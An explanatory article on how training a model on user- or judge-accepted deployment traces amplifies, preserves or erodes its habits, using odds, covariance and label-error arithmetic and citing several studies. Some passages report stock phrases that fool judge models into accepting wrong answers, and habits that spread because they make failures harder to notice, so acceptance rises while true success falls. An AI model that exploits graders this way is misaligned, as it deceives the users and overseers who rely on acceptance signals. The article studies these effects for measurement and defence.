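# When training on selected deployment traces amplifies a model's habit and when it only preserves it

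## The training loop and the three things that can happen to a habit

A large language model produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from examples. A company that runs such a model as an assistant also accumulates records of what the assistant did for its users. Some companies now train the next model on the records that a user, a test or an automated judge accepted. The new model learns skills from these records, but it also learns the old model's habits, such as its stock phrases and its ways of going about a job. From one model to the next, a habit can become more common, stay as common as before or disappear. Which of these happens depends on a few quantities, most of which a developer can measure.

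### One round of the loop

One pass through the loop is a round. For a coding assistant it goes like this:

1. The developer releases the current model, and programmers give it work: fix this bug, add this button.
2. The developer records each piece of work as a deployment trace, which holds the request, the steps the model took (files it read, commands it ran, edits it made) and the final output.
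3. Some traces pass a selection, because the programmer kept the edit, the project's tests passed, or a judge model (a second language model with instructions to grade the work) approved. The developer drops the rest.
4. The developer trains the next model on the accepted traces, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. The new model goes out to users and the next round starts.

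In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this loop in the laboratory with Qwen3 4B, a small open model. In each of five rounds, they gave the model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, checked every plan automatically, and fine-tuned the model on the traces whose plans worked. The last model solved more than twice as many puzzles as the starting one in every domain. They also ran the loop without the check in the block-stacking domain, where most of the gain came from selection. The number of solved puzzles rose from 52 to 154 with selection and from 52 to 79 without it, although the fifth model's training set held only 356 traces with selection and 4,017 without.

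When several valid traces solved the same puzzle, Corrêa and colleagues kept the one with the shortest plan, so their selection favoured brevity as well as success. The rule had little effect in this case because different generations often found plans of the same length for the same puzzle. The researchers favoured short plans on purpose, but a user who keeps some edits and discards others can favour a feature without meaning to.

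The same paper proves that fine-tuning on valid traces alone moves the model's parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when the reward is 1 for an accepted trace and 0 for a rejected one. An acceptance rule therefore works as a reward function even if nobody designed it as one. Rejected traces contribute nothing to the update, so a habit that occurs mostly in them becomes less common only because other behaviour takes up more of the training data.

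### Why developers do this, and what acceptance records

One reason to train on usage data is that it is cheaper. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that human-written training data is finite and expensive, while a deployed assistant yields a large stream of usage data cheaply. Dong, Liang and colleagues trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers finally left in the file, and the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. They kept refining the data pipeline during those months, so the rise reflects those changes as well as the training data. Usage data is also more realistic, because it comes from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) points out that developers can simulate a computer far more easily than the person using it. It draws on work at Cursor,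 a company that makes a code editor and trains its models on live use. GitHub also trains on interaction data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out.

The loop can also work without paid annotators. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people direct a model to pick out abstract shapes over several messages. The model then reread each conversation and classified the person's next message after each action as approval or complaint, and the researchers retrained it on the actions that drew approval. Task completion rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. At the end, they tested the original model again with the same pool of users, and it completed 33%, so the improvement was not simply due to users giving better instructions.

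In all these systems, the acceptance signal is mostly a by-product of people doing their work. In Cursor's completion tool, described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. People accept suggestions for many reasons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers label recordings of their own sessions with that year's Copilot. One label, "Deferring Thought For Later", was for suggestions that programmers accepted without fully checking, intending to check them afterwards. A programmer might accept a suggestion just to read it with proper code highlighting, since the pop-up showed it in a single colour.

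Coding agents, which run commands as well as write code, have not made approval much more deliberate. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use them. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that project maintainers decide on the fixes quickly and mostly without giving a reason. Among the merged fixes, the person who ran the agent also merged its work in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code.

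Even sincere feedback can be wrong when users cannot see the outcome. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small models as customer-service agents for simulated customers and fine-tuned them each night on the conversations that a separate model had classed as satisfactory. Of the accepted conversations, 80% were failures. The classifier had judged the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers had thanked the agent because they could not see that the change they had asked for was wrong or missing in the database.

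Acceptance still carries some information. When the model in the shapes experiment classed a message as approval, human annotators judged the user satisfied or neutral more than 90% of the time. But acceptance depends on the user's politeness, haste and what they could see, as well as on whether the model succeeded, and any of these may be correlated with a particular habit.

### The terms

A habit is a feature of behaviour that a trace either shows or does not show. The examples below all use a coding assistant's habit of asking the user a question before it edits any file.

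| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate (h) | The share of all traces in a round, accepted or not, that show the habit | The assistant asks first in 500 of 10,000 traces, so h = 5% |
| Acceptance rates (a_H, a_N) | The share of traces with the habit that pass selection (a_H), and the share of traces without it that do (a_N) | Users keep the result in 300 of the 500 traces that ask first (a_H = 60%) and in 4,750 of the other 9,500 (a_N = 50%) |
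| Selection ratio (R) | a_H divided by a_N | 60% / 50% = 1.2 |
| Faithful learner | A model that, after training, shows the habit at exactly the rate at which its training data showed it | 8% of the training traces ask first, and the new assistant asks first in 8% of its own |
| Fresh human data share (α) and human rate (g) | The share of a round's training data that people have newly made, and the rate at which that data shows the habit | Programmers write 2,000 of 10,000 training examples themselves (α = 20%) and ask first in 200 of the 2,000 (g = 10%) |
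| Fixed point | A habit rate that one more round leaves unchanged; it is stable if nearby rates move towards it | The assistant asks first in 12% of traces, and in 12% again after the next round. If a chance rise to 14% shrinks back towards 12% over later rounds, the point is stable |

A feature that comes in degrees needs a cut-off before it counts as a habit in this sense. For example, wordiness could be defined as writing more than 300 words of explanation.

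Calculating the base rate and the selection ratio R requires the rejected traces as well as the accepted ones. A developer who stores only what users accepted can count how often the habit occurs there, but has nothing to compare the count with. A stricter rule that lowers both acceptance rates by the same factor leaves less data but doesn't change R. For example, acceptance rates of 60% and 50% give the same ratio as 6% and 5%.

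The faithful learner is an idealisation, useful because it separates what selection does to the data from what training does to the model. α is also harder to determine for a real data set than the table suggests. Dong and colleagues, for example, trained on whatever code was in the file when the programmer moved on, which could be the model's unedited suggestion, a suggestion the programmer had corrected, or code the programmer had typed from scratch.

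### Preserved, amplified, faded

A training loop preserves a habit if the model keeps showing it at the same rate, and amplifies it if that rate rises with each round. If the rate falls with each round, the habit fades.

Kongsilp gives a clear example of a habit growing in some runs and shrinking in others. In a simulated online shop, a very small model reads a request, browses, and either buys something or runs out of steps. The habit is completing a purchase, which in this case is useful. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks. When the true outcome decided which attempts to train on, an attempt without a purchase could not pass, and after 14 nights the model bought something in 99% of the tasks. In other runs the judges also accepted failed attempts, and in the 12 runs that collapsed, purchases fell to 4%. All the runs used the same starting model and shop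 and differed mainly in which attempts were accepted, though some also varied the training set-up.

Selection preserves a habit when users accept traces with and without it at the same rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 traces, or 5%, show the habit, and users accept half of each group. The accepted set then contains 250 traces with the habit and 4,750 without, so the habit's share is still 5%.

| | With the habit | Without it | Share with the habit |
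| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traces | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Accepted traces | 250 | 4,750 | 5% |
| Next model (faithful learner), per 10,000 traces | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |

Selection discarded half the data but left the habit's rate at 5%. Because R is 1, the habit appears in the accepted traces at the base rate, and a faithful learner reproduces that rate. In a real round, users would not accept exactly half of the traces with the habit and exactly half of those without it, so the rate would vary around 5% by a few tenths of a percentage point. A move from 5.0% to 5.2% is therefore no evidence of growth.

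The same arithmetic applies to any starting rate. If 6,000 of the 10,000 traces show the habit, 3,000 of the 5,000 accepted traces do too, and the next model's rate stays at 60%. In the neutral case, every rate is a fixed point, but none is stable, because nothing returns the rate to its earlier value after it shifts.

A habit can therefore be common without growing. The habit in that last training set was already common before this round, perhaps because of the text that the original model learned from, and selection only preserved it. Someone who finds it in most of the examples may well conclude, wrongly, that the loop favours it. A habit at 1% that doubles every round, on the other hand, is easy to overlook and will be at 32% after five rounds. The developer cannot infer R from how common a habit is, and has to compare its rate among accepted traces with its rate among all traces from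 the same round.

A rise can also be a one-off. Suppose the rate goes from 5% to 6%. If a single odd batch of training data caused the rise and the loop is otherwise neutral, the rate stays at 6%. If the cause is a standing preference that raises the rate by a fifth every round, the next values are 7.2%, 8.6% and 10.4%. The two cases look identical after one round. The rate can also rise without any change in the model. For example, a week of unusually vague requests will make an assistant ask more questions, and the rate will drop again when the requests improve.

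Several rounds under unchanged conditions can separate these cases, but even then an early trend may not last. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, the model judged its own attempts for a simulated year, with the user's comments in view. The average test score, which in this shop mostly reflects whether the model completes a purchase, peaked at 52 out of 100 around day 6. It fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A test that stopped after the first week would have shown steady improvement. The models were tiny and the shoppers simulated, so the time scale will not carry over to a commercial assistant, but short tests could probably mislead there too.

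### Where the neutral case breaks

The neutral result needs equal acceptance, a faithful learner and no other training data. Real loops can depart from it in several places.

If the two groups are accepted at different rates, R is no longer 1, and the habit's share of the accepted traces differs from the base rate. This difference may reflect a real benefit of the habit. For example, an assistant that asks before editing may make fewer wrong edits.

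The acceptance label may be wrong more often when the habit is present. This habit-linked label error can raise R above 1 even if the habit does nothing for the work. For example, a judge model would have this effect if it tended to pass failed work when the assistant had asked a sensible question at the start. Finding out whether this happens in practice requires experiments with checkers whose errors follow a known pattern.

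Fine-tuning can exaggerate a habit in the data or learn it only partly. Even when R is exactly 1, a habit with a 5% rate in the data may have a 7% or 3% rate in the model.

Over repeated rounds, small changes in how often the habit appears can add up until it appears in every trace, disappears, or settles at some rate in between. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a validator's biases might accumulate over generations in this way, but they did not test this in their experiments.

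Fresh human data works against this drift, or at least changes where it ends, because each round adds examples in which the habit appears at the human rate g, regardless of what the last model did. In a commercial product, all of these effects can occur at once, and the developer may change the acceptance rule partway through.

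## How acceptance changes a habit's share

If users accept traces with a habit more often than traces without it, the habit has a larger share of the training data than of the model's output. The size of the increase depends only on the base rate h and the selection ratio R.

### The odds rule

Suppose the assistant asks a question before editing in 500 of 10,000 traces, and users accept 60% of those traces but only 40% of the others. The accepted set then contains 300 traces with the habit and 3,800 without it. The habit's share rises from 5% to 7.3% (300 of 4,100).

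In symbols, accepted traces with the habit make up h·a_H of all traces, and accepted traces without it make up (1 − h)·a_N. The habit's share among the accepted traces is therefore

share = h·a_H / (h·a_H + (1 − h)·a_N)

Dividing the top and the bottom by a_N leaves

share = hR / (1 + h(R − 1))

With h = 0.05 and R = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, this is 0.075 / 1.025, again 7.3%. A faithful learner shows the habit at that rate in the next round, so the same calculation then repeats with h = 0.073.

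Repeated rounds are easier to follow in odds, the number of traces with the habit divided by the number without it. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Selection keeps a fraction a_H of the traces with the habit and a fraction a_N of the rest, so it multiplies the odds by a_H / a_N, which is R. If R stays the same, n rounds multiply the odds by R to the power n.

| | R = 1.05 | R = 1.2 | R = 1.5 |
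| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| After 1 round | 5.2% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 6.3% | 11.6% | 28.6% |
| After 10 rounds | 7.9% | 24.6% | 75.2% |
| First round in which most traces show the habit | 61 | 17 | 8 |

While a habit is rare, its rate grows by a factor of nearly R each round. Growth then slows, because the rate cannot pass 100%. A habit at 1% with R = 2 reaches 24% after five rounds, whereas doubling the rate each round would give 32%. By the same rule, a habit becomes rarer when users accept traces with it less often than traces without it. If users accept 40% of the traces with the habit and 60% of the others, a habit at 5% falls to 3.4% after one round and 0.7% after five.

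An R of 1.05 could mean that users accept 42% of the traces with the habit and 40% of the rest. A developer with 500 traces that show the habit could not reliably detect this difference, since chance alone typically moves a_H by about two percentage points. With 50,000 such traces, the difference would be obvious. A small developer would therefore probably miss the slow case in the table.

The developer can find R by dividing the habit's odds among accepted traces by its odds among all traces from the same round. This doesn't require knowing the acceptance rates.

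R also cannot exceed 1 / a_N, because a_H cannot exceed 100%. A strict selection rule therefore allows a higher R than a lenient one. If users accept 80% of the traces without the habit, R is at most 1.25, however much they like the habit. If a selection rule accepts only 2% of those traces, R can be as high as 50.

The ten-round figures rely on the strong assumption that R stays constant. Users who welcome a question in one session out of twenty may find it tiresome in every session, and R would then fall as the habit spread. A given R has the same effect on the data whether the habit improves the work or only makes failures harder to notice.

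### The same change as a covariance

The change in h can also be written as a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Each trace gets a 1 if it shows the habit and a 0 if not, and a second 1 or 0 for whether users accepted it. The covariance is the mean of the two numbers' product minus the product of their means.

In the example, 300 of the 10,000 traces score 1 on both counts, so the mean of the products is 0.03. The means are 0.05 for the habit and 0.41 for acceptance, and their product is 0.0205. The covariance is 0.0095. Dividing it by the mean acceptance, 0.41, gives 0.023, which is the rise from 5.0% to 7.3%. In general:

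change in h = covariance of habit and acceptance / mean acceptance = h(1 − h)(a_H − a_N) / mean acceptance

The factor h(1 − h) is small when almost none or almost all of the traces show the habit, and largest when half of them do. This is why an R of 1.5 adds only 2.3 percentage points at the start but about 10 points in the eighth round, when the habit's share rises from 47% to 57%.

The covariance form also works for features that vary by degree, such as length, without a cut-off. Suppose half of the traces contain 200 words of explanation and users accept 40% of them, while the other half contain 400 words and users accept 60%. The average is 300 words over all traces and 320 over the accepted ones. The covariance of length and acceptance is 10 and the mean acceptance is 0.5. Dividing the covariance by the mean gives the 20-word difference between the two averages.

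*Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) presented this equation from evolutionary genetics as part of a general mathematical treatment of selection. In that version, the change in a gene's frequency from parents to offspring equals the covariance between how much of the gene a parent carries and how many offspring it has, divided by the mean number of offspring. In the training loop, each trace is a parent, and its number of "offspring" is 1 if it enters the training set and 0 if it doesn't.

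Price also gave an example from outside genetics that resembles the loop. If students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ, and the course doesn't change their IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter the course and those who complete it. If the course does change their IQ, the equation needs another term for that change. In the loop, this term would represent any effect of training on the habit beyond reproducing the data, so it is zero for a faithful learner.

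*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives many standard training algorithms from the full equation. Frank stresses that the equation only describes change and assumes nothing about its causes. It therefore holds in every round but cannot predict the next round on its own. The forecasts in the table depend on the added assumption that R stays constant.

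A close relative is the replicator equation, from the branch of game theory that studies how strategies spread in a population. As Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write it, a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the difference between the strategy's payoff and the average payoff. With acceptance as the payoff, and rounds in place of continuous time, this becomes

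change in h = h × (a_H − mean acceptance) / mean acceptance

which for the example is 0.05 × 0.19 / 0.41, or 0.023 once more. Because h multiplies everything else, a habit that appears in no trace stays at zero. Selection alone cannot invent a habit or revive one that has died out.

### Comparing the same kind of request

These formulas apply whether or not anyone wanted the habit. Price deliberately leaves preferences out of his definition of selection in *The Nature of Selection* (1995), written in about 1971 and published after his death. One of his examples is a prospector who picks samples of a mineral by the visible colour of gold. If the mineral also contains silver where it contains gold, the prospector collects extra silver without noticing it.

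A habit can become more common in the accepted set because of the kind of request it accompanies, even if the habit itself doesn't affect acceptance. Suppose the assistant tends to close with "All done!" after easy tasks and seldom after hard ones. Users accept 80% of the results on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, whether or not the phrase appears.

| | Traces | With the phrase | Accepted | Accepted, with the phrase | Phrase's share among accepted |
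| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 5,000 | 900 (18%) | 4,000 | 720 | 18% |
| Hard tasks | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 5,000 | 740 | 14.8% |

R is exactly 1 within both the easy tasks and the hard ones. Pooled over all tasks, however, users accept 74% of the traces with the phrase and 47% of those without it, so R appears to be 1.56. With that value, the odds rule would take the phrase from 10% to about 91% in ten rounds. The pooled R is above 1 because easy tasks make up a larger share of the accepted set than of the work that users bring.

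The result of training depends on whether the learner distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. If it does, it learns to use the phrase in 18% of easy tasks and 2% of hard ones, the same rates as before. Users still bring equal numbers of both, so the overall rate stays at 10% as long as nothing else changes.

A learner that could not tell easy tasks from hard ones would use the phrase in 14.8% of all tasks. The rate would then stay there, because the phrase would be equally common in both kinds of task and even the pooled R would be 1. A learner in between would approach 14.8% gradually. If its rate for each kind of task landed halfway between that kind's previous rate and the pooled 14.8%, its overall rate would go from 10% to 12.4%, 13.6% and 14.2% over three rounds. A real preference for the phrase would continue to raise the rate beyond 14.8%.

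Pooling can also hide a growing habit. Suppose the assistant asks before editing mostly on hard tasks, and that asking helps on hard and easy tasks alike.

| | Accepted when it asks first | Accepted when it doesn't | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 88 of 100 (88%) | 3,920 of 4,900 (80%) | 1.1 |
| Hard tasks | 270 of 900 (30%) | 820 of 4,100 (20%) | 1.5 |
| All tasks | 358 of 1,000 (36%) | 4,740 of 9,000 (53%) | 0.68 |

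A faithful learner that can tell easy tasks from hard ones will ask first in 2.2% of the easy ones and 24.8% of the hard ones, or 13.5% overall. The pooled figures suggest instead that the habit will fall from 10% to 7.0%.

So a developer has to measure R within one kind of request, ideally within a single request. They can have the model attempt the same request many times and compare the acceptance rates of attempts with and without the habit. The odds rule then gives the habit's next rate for that request. The habit's overall rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how often users make each request, not by how often they accept the result.

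Most requests in live traces occur only once, so the developer can rarely compare responses to the same request. The developer can group similar requests, but the groups may be too coarse. A "hard tasks" group could include both tricky bugs and vague instructions, which differ in how often users accept the response and how often the model asks questions. Differences between users cause the same problem. If patient users write longer requests and also accept more responses, habits that the model shows more often on long requests will look more popular than they are.

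### Acceptance as a hidden reward

Corrêa and colleagues' proof connects the arithmetic so far, which concerns the training data, to how training changes the model. In REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, a model produces outputs and each output receives a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that outputs become more probable in proportion to their reward. On average, these adjustments move the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

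With a reward of 1 for a valid trace and 0 for an invalid one, the proof by Corrêa and colleagues has three steps:

1. For each trace, REINFORCE calculates the change in the parameters that would make the trace more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and averages over all traces.
2. Invalid traces have a reward of 0, so they drop out of the sum. What remains is the sum over the valid traces, divided by the number of all traces.
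3. Fine-tuning on valid traces uses the same sum, divided by the number of valid traces.

The two updates therefore differ only in length. The REINFORCE update is the other multiplied by the share of traces that passed, so if 41% passed, it is 0.41 times as long. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a reward nobody wrote down could work against a model's safety training.

A toy model whose only parameter is the log odds of the habit connects the proof to the covariance. Raising this parameter makes traces with the habit more probable. For this model, the steps above give a REINFORCE update of h(1 − h)(a_H − a_N), which is the covariance of habit and acceptance. The fine-tuning update is this covariance divided by mean acceptance, which is the right-hand side of Price's equation. Both updates are positive when R is above 1 and zero when R is 1.

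The direction of an update does not determine how far the model moves. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), fine-tuning on rewarded outputs, if run to completion, fits the model to the distribution of its earlier outputs, reweighted by their reward. With a yes/no reward, that is the distribution of the accepted traces. In the example, a complete fit raises the habit's share from 5% to 7.3%, the same as for a faithful learner, and more training on the same traces raises it no further. If training stops early, the share ends up between those two figures. REINFORCE with new traces after every update has no such stopping point and would keep raising the share.

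Single updates also change rare habits slowly. When acceptance is 60% with the habit and 40% without it, the toy model's REINFORCE update is 0.0095 at a base rate of 5% and 0.05 at a base rate of 50%. Hennes and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. The standard update is multiplied by the action's own probability, a factor the replicator equation lacks. The odds rule therefore gives the right direction for any of these methods, but its count of rounds is based on training until the model matches the data in each round.

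Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on positively rewarded samples was competitive with GRPO and PPO, two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms used on language models. They tested reasoning tasks, not stylistic habits, but their result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning only on accepted traces is too weak to reinforce a habit.

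Corrêa and colleagues also cover training sets that include accepted traces from earlier models. An old trace then counts for more if the current model has become less likely to produce it. Old traces slow a habit's growth. If the second training set in the example mixed accepted traces from the first and second rounds equally, the habit would reach about 9% instead of 10.6%.

The proof treats all requests together, but the distinction between kinds of request still applies. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a result by Davis and Recht (2025) that, with right-or-wrong rewards, several popular reinforcement learning methods try to maximize an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer to a given prompt. On that account, a habit gains share only where it makes acceptance more likely for the same request, so "All done!" would gain nothing from being common in easy tasks.

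A real model, however, uses the same parameters for every request, so training on one kind of request can change how it responds to another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. They labelled multiple-choice questions either A or B and taught the model two personas. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the opposite. At first the model opened its reply with each name about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name.

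The model came to call itself Alice in nearly every reply, under both labels. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. Saying "I am Alice" was associated with reward on A questions, and training spread the habit to B questions, where it did harm. The model could tell the labels apart, since Alice's behaviour depends on them. The same pattern appeared in three other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

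Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the link between name and behaviour, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like this. The nearest equivalent in a deployment loop would be a kind of request on which users accept almost nothing. The training set would contain few examples of such requests, so the model's behaviour on them would depend mostly on what it had learned elsewhere. Even if a habit has an R of 1 within these requests, its rate may still change.

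### Five rounds of planning puzzles

Corrêa and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3 4B tested whether the loop improves a skill, so it gives only indirect evidence about habits. The puzzles came from three domains: Blocksworld (restacking blocks), Rovers (planning the work of Mars robots) and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze). The researchers ran the whole loop three times with the 1,000 tasks in each domain.

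| Domain | Tasks solved at the start | After one round | After five rounds | Gain | Solved in all three runs, start and end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 154 | 196% | 5 and 38 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 206 | 401% | 1 and 105 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 97 | 196% | 9 and 60 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and continuing to ten rounds brought smaller gains. The later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the starting model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth model found many of up to 35.

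The odds rule is a poor forecast when the "habit" is producing a working plan. The checker accepted every working plan and no others, so R was infinite and all the accepted traces had the feature. A learner that reproduced the feature as often as it appeared in those traces would have solved every puzzle after one round. In Blocksworld, the model went from 52 solved tasks to 110. Unlike a stock phrase, which a model can copy into any reply, a correct plan has to be worked out for each task. The model also had no accepted traces for the tasks it had never solved.

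The Blocksworld run without selection departs from the faithful learner in the other direction. The model trained on both working and failed plans, so R was 1, yet it still improved, ending at 79 solved tasks. Corrêa and colleagues attribute this to better command of the planning language and more reliable instruction-following. The best measure of what selection added is therefore the gap between 79 and the 154 tasks solved with selection, not the whole rise from the starting model.

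Reasoning length is more like an ordinary habit. When the shortest plans for a task tied, the researchers kept the trace with the shorter reasoning. Average reasoning length changed by only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) in each domain, falling in Blocksworld and Sokoban and rising in Rovers. Ties were common, so the rule probably was applied, but only on tasks that more than one model had solved. The later models were also solving puzzles that needed longer plans, which may have required longer reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a preference for brevity would accumulate. A choice among several candidates also follows a different formula from a yes/no check.

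The researchers deliberately tested every model on the same 1,000 tasks per domain that supplied its training traces, to find out whether a model could learn to solve more tasks using only its own earlier successes. The gains may therefore include some memorised solutions. Memorising can't have been very effective, though. The researchers kept at most one trace per task, so the 356 traces behind the fifth Blocksworld model should have covered 356 different tasks, but the model solved only 154. It is still unclear how well the trained models would do on new puzzles from the same domains.

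## How errors in the acceptance label favour a habit

A selection ratio R above 1 can come from a habit that improves the work or from one that makes bad work easier to accept. Telling these apart takes three more rates, each measured separately for traces with the habit (subscript H) and without it (subscript N):

- The true success rate (q) is the share of traces that really did what the user wanted.
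- The true-acceptance rate (T) is the share of successful traces that users accept.
- The false-acceptance rate (F) is the share of failed traces that users accept.

With a perfect label, T is 1 and F is 0.

### Merit and error

The accepted traces consist of successes that users accepted and failures that they accepted by mistake. The acceptance rates are therefore

a_H = q_H·T_H + (1 − q_H)·F_H

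a_N = q_N·T_N + (1 − q_N)·F_N

Epidemiologists use the same sum when they estimate how common a disease is from medical records. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* defines the recorded rate as the share of people correctly recorded as ill plus the share wrongly recorded as ill. If 10% of people are ill, and 70% of the ill and 10% of the healthy are recorded as ill, the recorded rate is 7% + 9% = 16%.

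To separate merit from error, suppose that users judged traces with the habit exactly as they judge the others. They would then accept a share q_H·T_N + (1 − q_H)·F_N of them. The gap a_H − a_N splits at this imaginary rate:

1. The imaginary rate minus a_N is q_H·T_N + (1 − q_H)·F_N − q_N·T_N − (1 − q_N)·F_N. Collecting the terms with T_N and those with F_N gives (q_H − q_N)·T_N − (q_H − q_N)·F_N, or (q_H − q_N)(T_N − F_N).
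2. a_H minus the imaginary rate is q_H·T_H + (1 − q_H)·F_H − q_H·T_N − (1 − q_H)·F_N, or q_H(T_H − T_N) + (1 − q_H)(F_H − F_N).
3. Adding the two results gives the whole gap:

a_H − a_N = (q_H − q_N)(T_N − F_N) + q_H(T_H − T_N) + (1 − q_H)(F_H − F_N)

| Term | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (q_H − q_N)(T_N − F_N) | Merit | The habit changes how often the work succeeds, and the label partly reflects this |
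| q_H(T_H − T_N) | Recognition | Users accept real successes more or less often when the habit is present |
| (1 − q_H)(F_H − F_N) | Leniency | Users accept failures more or less often when the habit is present |

The error terms, recognition and leniency, are zero if errors are equally common in both groups of traces. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls this non-differential misclassification. It calls unequal errors differential misclassification, and in the training loop these are habit-linked label errors. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* assumes equal error rates when comparing two groups of patients, but warns that researchers should justify this assumption. A developer who assumes that users judge all traces alike should justify that assumption too.

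The gap can also be split by starting from how users treat traces with the habit. The merit term then has the factor T_H − F_H, and the error terms are weighted by q_N. This somewhat changes the shares of the gap attributed to merit and error, but not the gap itself or R.

### Which habits grow

If label errors are equally common in traces with and without the habit, the two groups' acceptance rates differ only if their success rates do. The loop therefore amplifies a habit that helps, even with perfect labels. For example, if 60% of traces with the habit succeed and 50% of the others do, perfect labels give R = 0.60/0.50 = 1.2.

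Errors can weaken this preference for useful habits even when their rates are equal in both groups. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, users accept 66% of the traces with the habit and 60% of the rest, so R falls to 1.1. The false acceptances cause the drop. If users accepted only half of the successes and none of the failures, the acceptance rates would be 30% and 25%, and R would still be 1.2.

A habit that makes no difference to success has no merit term, so within one kind of request, selection can amplify it only through label errors correlated with the habit. The common claim that amplification requires such errors is therefore true of these habits, but not of all habits.

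Unless the label is worse than chance, a harmful habit has a negative merit term and grows only if the error terms outweigh it. A label is worse than chance when users accept failures more often than successes. T_N − F_N is then negative, so the merit term favours the harmful habit.

Suppose users accept 90% of successes whether or not the assistant asked a question first. They accept 10% of failures if it didn't ask and 30% if it did, perhaps because they check the result less carefully after a question. Half of the traces without a question succeed, so a_N is 0.5.

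| Success rate with the habit (q_H) | Merit | Leniency | a_H | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | +0.12 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 1/3 | −0.13 | +0.13 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.16 | +0.14 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The break-even point is a success rate of one third. A habit that lowers the success rate from 50% to 40% still spreads. With an R of 1.08, it goes from 5% to about 10% of traces in ten rounds. If it reached every trace, users would accept 54% of the work, but only 40% of it would succeed. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the model had improved.

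Now suppose users accept 30% of failures in both groups, and both groups have a success rate of 50%. Both acceptance rates are 60%, so R is 1 and the habit stays at its old rate. If 500 of 10,000 traces show the habit, this case has 2,000 wrong labels, compared with 1,050 in the first row of the table, where the habit is amplified even though the label is more accurate.

The leniency term also depends on how often the work fails. With T and F as in the table, but a success rate of 10% in both groups, the acceptance rates are 36% and 18%, and R is 2. With a success rate of 90%, R is only 1.02. The same lapse in checking therefore doubles the habit's odds in each round on very hard tasks but barely changes them on easy ones. If the model improves over several rounds while the tasks stay the same, R should fall towards 1.

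Errors can also make a useful habit less common. Suppose some users find questions annoying and accept only 70% of successful work that began with one, compared with 90% of other successes. They accept 10% of failures either way. If questions raise the success rate from 50% to 60%, the acceptance rate is 46% with a question and 50% without, so R is 0.92 and the habit becomes less common. Questions would have to raise the success rate to two thirds to keep the habit at its current frequency.

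Automatic checkers make habit-linked errors both in accepting wrong answers and in rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic rewards used to train language models. Checkers that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had most often rejected these because of their language, format or notation. An unusual way of writing answers therefore has a low T_H.

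Judge models more often accept wrong answers. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only to 6.0% with the judge that Gupta and Joshi list as GPT-o1. A developer therefore cannot assume that an F_H measured for one judge applies to another.

Measuring these rates requires an audit, because acceptance logs record R but not whether the work succeeded. The developer could check the true outcomes of randomly chosen traces until they have found 100 failures with the habit and 100 without it. Rates of 30% and 10% would then be easy to tell apart, because their standard errors would be about five and three percentage points. Traces that nobody accepted or rejected need to be treated separately, rather than counted as rejections.

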